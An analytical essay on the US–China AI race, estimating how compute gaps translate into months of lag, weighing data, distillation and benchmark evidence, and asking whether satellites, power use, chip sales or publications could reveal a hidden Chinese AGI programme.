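Suppose the leading country has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and effective compute in both grows by a factor of *G* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown *R*-fold. In months, this takes

lag = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*G*)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, *G* is 15 and a 16-fold gap means a lag of about 12 months. If efficiency grows sixfold, *G* is 30 and the lag is about 10 months. The table applies the formula to several gaps, always with compute growing fivefold a year. The last row uses the ratio between the training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, the largest American and Chinese runs of 2025 in Luong's list.

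| Compute gap | Lag if efficiency grows 3× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 11 times | 11 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 33 times | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |

The lag grows much more slowly than the gap. With *G* at 15, doubling the gap adds only about three months to the lag, whether the gap goes from 5 to 10 or from 16 to 32. By this estimate, export controls that halved China's compute would set it back about three months, as long as they did not also slow its later growth.

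The result is similar on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. A 16-fold difference in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln(16), or 0.47 points, and the best models have gained 0.55 points a year, so the follower would be about ten months behind. Progress seems to have sped up in April 2024, to 0.69 points a year, which would reduce the lag to about eight months. The lag can therefore shorten because everyone is moving faster, even if the follower is no closer in capability.

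The formula assumes that compute grows equally fast in both countries. If Chinese compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, China would need 15 months rather than 12 to reach the present American level, and the compute gap would widen by two-thirds each year. The formula also assumes that both countries get new algorithms at the same time. If Chinese developers learned of each improvement six months late, the 12-month lag would become nearly 15. Distillation and theft shorten the lag by letting a follower copy a capability with fewer resources than it took to develop. Late-2026 estimates put the actual lag at three to nine months, which is shorter than the table's figures for gaps of 11-fold or more if efficiency grows threefold a year.

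How each country divides its compute also matters, so a state programme could make a large difference. Suppose America had 16 times as much compute as China, split equally among five companies, while Beijing pooled all of China's. Each American company would then have only about 3 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and China's lag would fall from 12 months to about 5. Gathering the chips would be very hard, but this is the best technical argument for a Chinese state programme, and it is why evidence of pooling would be so important.

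If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the efficiency figures in the table may be too high for a follower, because some of the measured gain comes from growth in compute. With no gain in efficiency, a 16-fold gap would take 21 months to close. The formula would not hold under recursive self-improvement. If the leader's AI began to speed up its research before the follower's did, the leader's effective compute would grow faster and the lag could keep getting longer.

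### The quantity and quality of data

A developer with less compute also needs less data. Under the DeepMind rule, one with a sixteenth of the compute should train a model a quarter of the size on a quarter of the data. If it used more data, it would have to make the model smaller still, and the result would usually be worse. According to Luong, Epoch has estimated that leading American companies may run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. The shortage should affect Chinese companies with smaller training runs later, because they would need less text.

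Chinese developers may also have less text to train on. China's National Data Administration says Chinese-language material makes up 60 to 80 per cent of the training data for most of the country's models, and Luong notes that censors keep deleting Chinese web pages. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a widely used adjustment to the scaling law in which the value of repeated text decays exponentially with each repetition.

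Better data is more useful to a developer short of chips, because it lets a model learn more from the same amount of compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared improvements in data with improvements in models between 2019 and 2025. The early dataset was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later one was drawn from the whole web by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. A naive reading of their result is that most progress in pre-training over this period came from better data, but they caution against that reading.

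The experiment was small, so it could have missed improvements that only help large models. This is less of a problem because both model designs were transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes to transformers since 2017 help small and large models about equally. The size of the data gain is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which the best new dataset was reportedly ten times as efficient, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

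If data did contribute this much, "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for what the yearly estimates measure. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to using the term for everything that compute doesn't explain. The distinction between algorithms and data matters for China because companies often publish a new algorithm but keep their best data private. A follower can read about the algorithm, but it has to recreate the data, buy it or extract it from another company's model.

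Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to score them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build them, for example to teach AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He takes this as a sign that current AI models still learn much less flexibly than people do. If they needed millions of examples of every job, collecting those examples might take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this objection to very rapid AI progress and concludes that a shortage of data would slow such progress but not stop it.

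### Whether China's factories give it a data advantage

Luong argues that American chip controls do not affect one of China's main advantages. Chinese companies give their models away, so factories can adopt them cheaply and, as in the Wuhan project, supply data that improves the next version. Most factory models are small and do a single task, so they don't need the best chips. At one Guangdong factory, AI that checks products with high-definition cameras cut the rate of equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year.

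Beijing declared data a "factor of production" in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and has since set up exchanges where companies can trade it. The USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) argues that public web text no longer gives developers much of an edge because they all have it. Company records and data from machines remain scarce, and Chinese policy aims at these. The USCC's 2026 annual report also has a chapter on the subject, "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize".

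Data from China's many factories has to be usable and has to reach the people who train models, and the USCC brief raises doubts about both. It reports that 85 per cent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete in 2023, and that datasets on local exchanges are often duplicates or of low quality. Only about a fifth of data transactions went through the official exchanges in 2024, and large private companies don't want to share data that gives them an advantage over rivals. Tang Jie of Zhipu has called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

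Some of the official enthusiasm for data also comes more from accounting than from AI. Since 2024, Chinese companies have been able to list data as an asset, which makes their finances look stronger. In June 2026 Beijing stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because companies that borrow on behalf of local governments were using them to get around debt limits.

Giving models away can also weaken the feedback that Luong describes. When a factory downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees none of the resulting data unless the factory shares it. A developer does see what people type into its own chatbots and coding tools, and American companies have the advantage there. According to Luong, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, compared with 451 million for DeepSeek. GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant, had 304 million,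 while Baidu's equivalent had fewer than 2 million. These visits show where people work with AI, though privacy rules and customers' choices limit what companies can train on.

The kind of data matters even more. Frontier developers want good text, realistic office tasks, and difficult maths and software problems with answers a program can check. Images of faulty parts from a production line may be excellent for training an inspection model, but would do little to help a language model write software or carry out AI research. Luong's own argument is mainly that small, specialised models may matter more to the economy than frontier models. That could well be true, but it concerns who profits from AI, and China could profit most without getting any closer to AGI.

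The volume of data doesn't settle much either. The head of the National Data Administration reported that China had built more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025. At about 4 bytes a token, the text used to train Qwen3-Max would fill only 0.14 petabytes. Video and sensor readings take up so much space that a huge collection may contain little that a frontier developer wants. The United States also has large collections of such data. The largest training set in Luong's comparison, at 9,000 trillion tokens, belongs to an Nvidia model that learns from video of the physical world.

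Factory data would matter much more if Zhu Songchun and others are right that AGI has to come from systems that act in the world. The draft of China's 15th Five-Year Plan left room for this approach when it called for exploring paths to general AI, including embodied AI, and for using practical deployments to improve models. *The Robotics Data Gap* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that China established more than 40 government-backed robot training centres in 2025. At such centres, people train robots and record the movements. This investment in data could help build general-purpose robots, but it also suggests that ordinary factory work doesn't produce enough of the right kind.

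Chip controls would still affect this route. A small inspection model can run on modest hardware, but a large general model that learns from video needs a great deal of compute to train, as a language model does. By the same formula, training a model of the same size on ten times as much data takes ten times as much compute.

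## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why

The last part of the race claim is that China is close enough to the American frontier for its progress to matter. This is the easiest part to test, because most of the models are publicly available. By most measures in 2026, the best Chinese models were four to nine months behind the best American ones. People disagree more about why the gap is so small. If China is keeping up through its own research, it could one day pull ahead, which might not be possible if it relies on copying.

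### Measuring the gap

A gap in months usually means the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI calculates it from its Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used data on how many hours a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes cybersecurity results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a wider set of benchmarks.

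| Measure | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Capabilities Index | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks | Open-weight and closed models up to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 70 narrow cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | 4 to 7 months |
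| US government benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, April 2026 | 8 months |

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a fair guide to China's. Epoch AI's four-month estimate of that lag counts back to the date when a closed model first reached the open model's level. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points on its index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. The two figures can both be right, because closed models may have jumped ahead since they first reached the open model's level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another. That measure is more useful in a race, but nobody can know it for today's American models until China matches them.

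Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did very well on one kind of test and poorly on another. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, at 40 per cent lower cost. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported these results the day after the release.

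Six days later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of their tests, ExploitBench, a model must try to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of 24 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at this work. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

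The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would do less.

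Zhipu's next model seems to have done better. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from five months earlier. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for the newer Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* cautions that this is a single measure, and nobody had independently verified the score.

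### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each test rewards. Arena's voters judge one answer at a time, and a web page that looks good can win their vote. An attack on a network takes dozens of steps, and a model that gets stuck on one of them goes no further. Other tests are now too easy to separate the best models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top Chinese and American models only 2.7 per cent apart. It is hard to convert a difference in scores into a lag in time without also knowing how fast scores are rising.

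Developers can also tune their models to public tests. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's private testing put it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models only in maths.

The Decoder also thinks CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's results show the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025. The three organisations report different trends, so it is hard to be confident about any of them. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks that open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would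 overtake closed ones in less than a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the autumn's results did not follow its trend.

In early September, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, an 18-point gap, according to Tom's Hardware. American companies had released better models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. Epoch's comparison was less dramatic, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

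Epoch dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month gap, for a total of about nine.

### From 16 times the compute to a six-month lead

A lead of six or seven months is small for a country with so much more computing power. The Institute for Progress has tried to account for it, in an analysis that ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* both describe. It has four steps:

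1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. On dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Something has therefore made up the other six and a half months.
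4. A separate estimate of what distillation is worth, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with training small models on R1's outputs, also comes to about six and a half months.

80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows from a formula in which the lag in months is proportional to the logarithm of the compute gap, so halving the lag is equivalent to cutting a 16-fold gap to fourfold.

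The second step is plausible because a 13-month lead corresponds to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year, which is close to the rate in the previous section. But the result depends heavily on the size of the compute gap and the true lag. The table varies both while keeping the growth rate the same.

| Compute gap | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain if the true lag is 6.5 months | Left to explain if it is 9 months |
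|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 1 month | Nothing |
| 10 times | 11 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 4 months |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has also used a smaller gap, of about 10 times China's compute, in a policy paper on the automation of AI research. It puts the US lead at about eight months and says that stopping distillation could add about seven more. By the arithmetic in the table, a 10-fold gap should produce an 11-month lead, so distillation would explain only the three-month difference. Distillation could still be worth seven months if Chinese labs would otherwise do worse than their compute implies. However, the seven-month figure comes from "a US industry estimate", and American AI companies want the government to help stop distillation.

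Uncounted chips are therefore a serious rival explanation. If China has a fifth of America's compute, as the highest estimates of its total imply, almost nothing is left to explain. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies this year bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. IFP repeats a White House claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips in Thailand.

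National chip totals may also be the wrong comparison. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A Chinese lab that puts most of its chips into one model may come close to an American lab that has far more chips but divides them among customers, experiments and several models.

Better algorithms could explain some of the rest. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese labs lead the world in efficiency research. ChinaTalk's author doubts that this closes much of the gap, partly because American labs can also use what Chinese labs publish. American ideas spread to China too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. A lab that is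 behind can learn American methods from papers or new employees without distilling American models.

China also has many of the people needed to use such ideas. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis cited by TIME. The share of top AI researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates capabilities that come from China's own chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments or espionage. Nobody has measured all these contributions, so attributing the entire remainder to distillation probably exaggerates its effect.

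### The evidence on distillation

Distillation has become more useful as American companies have changed how they train their models. They now use more than half of their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can avoid much of that computation by training on solutions that another model has already found. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

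OpenAI and Google have accused Chinese companies of distillation, but Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate in April. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. These totals are far larger than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But Anthropic can see only what passes through its own service, not what a customer later trains on. It also competes with the companies it accuses.

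The US government supports the accusation. A White House memo in April described tens of thousands of proxy accounts but named no Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of November says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs. It adds that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data.

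The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies could explain why Americans choose Chinese models, but they would know little about how Zhipu or Moonshot trained their models. The committees' conclusion about distillation therefore probably relies on federal investigators, classified briefings and the American developers they consulted.

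The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese researchers were using American models to write answers and code for training, and that companies had built software to automate the work. Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories. This shows that the practice is common, but much of it produces small specialised models, so it does little to explain how the best Chinese models keep up.

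Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. When American officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments. Distillation is legal, and American companies use it on their own models. The dispute is mainly about fake accounts and breaches of terms of service.

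Some independent specialists doubt that the reported distillation campaigns achieved much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the right data can help a lab catch up much faster, but calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described in February "very mixed". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that developers use distilled data mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. If so, a trailing lab still needs plenty of compute. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that start-ups distil because they lack data, while large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. That distinction looks weaker now that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling too.

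The cyber results provide mixed, indirect evidence about the allegations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak results support them. One possible reason is that safeguards on American models block much of the help with hacking, so a follower would find it easier to copy their ordinary coding than their hacking skills. But Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, so if Zhipu's model really matches it at building exploits, Zhipu probably did not get there simply by copying Mythos Preview's answers.

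Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts, which allows a better test of how much distillation helps Chinese labs. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects some distillers to get around them. If distillation has halved what would otherwise be a 13-month gap, and the defences hold, China's lag should grow towards a year. Tom's Hardware reports that it may already be heading for nine months. But new limits on renting chips arrived at about the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer accelerators, so it will be hard to separate the effect of the chip limits from that of the distillation defences.

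### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The argument over how Chinese labs keep up became serious with DeepSeek, which released V3, a general model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built from V3, a month later. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the training cost at about $5.6 million. This covered 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the cost of owning the chips when they were not training V3, and the later work on R1.

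The figure is plausible for the one training run it describes. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. To do that in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips would have to run at about a third of their 16-bit peak, which is normal.

DeepSeek had not claimed to have built an AI lab for $5.6 million, but many people took that figure for the cost of building a rival to OpenAI. Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value in one day, the largest such loss in Wall Street history. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and others concluded that China had caught up and that export controls had failed. Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI* recounts that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called the $5.6 million figure "categorically false" because the infrastructure for advanced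 AI usually costs hundreds of millions. He was right about the cost of running such a lab. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs.

The comparison with American companies was also less dramatic than it seemed. Dario Amodei wrote that month that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. He described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, and said its lower cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. Amodei was a competitor arguing for export controls, but Epoch and CAISI have since published similar estimates of the gap.

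The accusation of copying also dates from that month. OpenAI said DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". When DeepSeek published its R1 research in *Nature* in September 2025, it denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but accepted that V3's web training data would have included some text written by other AI models. In the same paper, DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. DeepSeek had shown that a good lab could follow closely on much less compute, but nearly two years after R1, Chinese models are still about six months behind.

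### Staying close without passing

Hindustan Times compares China's labs to a water-skier, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk instead uses the cycling term "drafting", because distillation is only one of the benefits of following. For example, companies sell new training environments to the leading labs at a high price, then offer them for less a few months later. By then, everyone also knows which research methods worked. Drafting would explain how China has kept up with such a fast-moving frontier, since faster American progress gives a follower more to learn from.

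Some Chinese founders see the limits of copying other companies' models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling them. AI Under Heaven cites one report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, and a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his view that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep narrowing the gap but make Claude hard to surpass. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work.

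A follower can still overtake in some areas. Because a program can test whether code works, a Chinese lab can start from an American model's solutions and use reinforcement learning to find better ones. But this takes its own compute, and once there is nothing left to copy, the lab has to make all further progress itself. Stealing model weights would be a faster way to catch up. IFP warns that American companies can't yet prevent this, but a thief would get only the leader's current model and would still need chips to improve on it.

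China is therefore close in the sense that its models will probably match any American model's abilities within a year, and anyone who downloads the open-weight ones will have the same abilities. A Chinese company is much less likely to reach AGI first by its present methods. CNAS (2026) worries that Chinese developers are gaining from each generation of American models just as AI approaches the point where it could speed up AI research. If AI made research ten times faster, a company with a six-month lead could do five years' worth of work at today's pace before a follower reached its starting point. It could also keep its best models for its own use during those months, and a follower could then learn little from them without stealing them.

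## Whether a state could hide an AGI programme

Nobody has published evidence that Beijing is pooling chips, building a cluster for AGI or putting an official in charge of such a project. People who believe the race claim can answer that a government building AGI would keep it secret. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that a huge command complex China's military is building near the capital might also house a data centre for AGI. He admits that he found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that the Communist Party would try to conceal any.

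A lack of reports about a secret programme is evidence against its existence only if outsiders would probably have noticed it. A small research group might leave no trace, but a project to match the best American models would need something like 100,000 accelerators, along with electricity, buildings, suppliers and staff, each of which gives outsiders a chance to notice it.

### Electricity, heat and buildings

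An AI accelerator draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 150 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, imply that the computing equipment there draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a Huawei cluster as powerful as 100,000 H100s would draw about 210 megawatts before cooling.

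National statistics would not reveal a load of this size, because 150 megawatts is just over 0.01 per cent of China's electricity use. The local utility would notice it, since a data centre draws almost the same power day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international limits on AI, point out that smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Investigators could use electricity records to list places to check, but they would need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign observer in China is unlikely to get.

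Satellites can look for AI data centres without the host state's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling equipment is the most useful of these because nearly all the electricity the building uses becomes heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says infrared images can also detect this heat directly. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of what satellites can detect when nobody is trying to hide the site. They assume each chip uses about 1 kilowatt.

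| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How easy the site is to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | No distinctive sign |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly detectable |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | The same equipment, in much larger numbers | Detectable |

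The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single test in which Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tried out a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say nobody can fully rule out that a government is hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

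The Horinger data centre shows how much outsiders can learn about a large Chinese site. Satellite images show workers clearing the land in October 2023, 20 months before the first building began operating. Epoch AI used blurred colours over spinning fans, vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside to judge when each building started up. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. For the next building, Epoch AI also used a local government notice that construction had passed its final checks. Huawei wasn't hiding the project, which began with an official ceremony.

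Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. It once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated that the site could handle 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible. Floor area is a poor guide to a system's size, as Sugon 8000's compact machine room shows, but putting the same number of chips in a smaller room does not reduce the heat they give off.

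Open-source researchers also know far less about China than about the United States. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 78 per cent. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or earlier research, and then looks for it on satellite images. When Globaia mapped the database's 86 sites for *The Build-out*, only three were Chinese, which it attributes to the limits of open sources. Most of the 52 large facilities counted by China's industry ministry are therefore missing from the best public database, and an unannounced one could easily be missing too.

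The larger problem is that satellites can't show what a data centre is for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with what their owners had announced, and found inconsistencies. Images are a useful check on construction, but they can't show the chips inside or what they are doing. Satellite photographs helped to end the American "missile gap" scare of around 1960 because a missile site has only one purpose, whereas a data centre for AGI could look exactly like one that serves a chatbot.

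This also limits how far the research on enforcement applies to China today. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether inspectors could find computing power that a country had failed to declare under an agreement, in which case a large undeclared site would itself be a violation. No such agreement exists now, so a new data centre in Inner Mongolia is not suspicious in itself, and someone would have to learn who is using it to know whether it matters.

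### Chip sales and public documents

Observers can also try to account for every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million, which gives a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a figure implied by the statement in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that Horinger has 7 per cent of its computing capacity. A secret cluster of that size would need roughly all of the untraced chips, but one of 100,000 would need only a tenth of them, so sales records can't rule out a cluster of the smaller size.

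Chinese chips would be harder for foreigners to trace, but there are fewer of them. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would take about 11 per cent of Huawei's expected 2026 output. Huawei's other customers, who are already short of chips, might notice if that share went to an unidentified buyer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data centre also needs many other specialised components, so its suppliers' records and public statements could reveal it.

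Investment approvals and requests for bids can reveal a project before it has any chips. Bloomberg used such documents in a July 2025 investigation, *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, to find plans for about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. Chinese companies wanted to fill the centres with Nvidia chips that American rules barred them from buying. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to supply computing services.

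Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of the chips were meant for one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The machine would have been roughly the size discussed above, in a remote area and with government backing. The project was public knowledge within nine months of approval. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* says that Bloomberg confirmed where it was under construction.

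The documents did not show where the chips would come from, and Bloomberg found no evidence that the companies had obtained them. The documents did show some of the planned uses, at least one of them commercial. According to The Decoder, the energy company Nyocor planned to lease its first 250 servers to Infinigence AI, a firm that sells computing power. The published accounts of the inquiry contain no evidence of a state AGI project.

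Tom's Hardware also reports that people familiar with American investigations into chip smuggling had not known about the Xinjiang projects. Governments can evidently overlook plans described in public documents, so the lack of an official American warning about a Chinese AGI programme is weaker evidence against one than it seems. But local officials in Xinjiang had little reason to hide their plans, because they were offering subsidies to attract investors. A secret programme would be much less likely to publish its requests for bids.

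### Scientists and engineers

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery about uranium that he and a colleague had published in 1940. He found none, and noticed that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. Flyorov concluded that their work had become secret. In April, five months before General Groves took over the Manhattan Project, he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. American physicists had begun to withhold such papers in 1940, so it took him about two years to notice the gap.

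Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not how large it was or how close it was to success. Soviet spies had already obtained British plans for a bomb in 1941, so Stalin did not have to rely on Flyorov's guess.

Missing papers would be harder to interpret in AI, because leading American companies already publish little about how they train their best models, for commercial reasons. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't imply a government project. The best Chinese companies still publish many of their methods, and it would be stronger evidence of one if several stopped at about the same time than if only one did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint, and research needs relatively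 few chips. It adds that monitoring published work might catch people who openly break restrictions on research.

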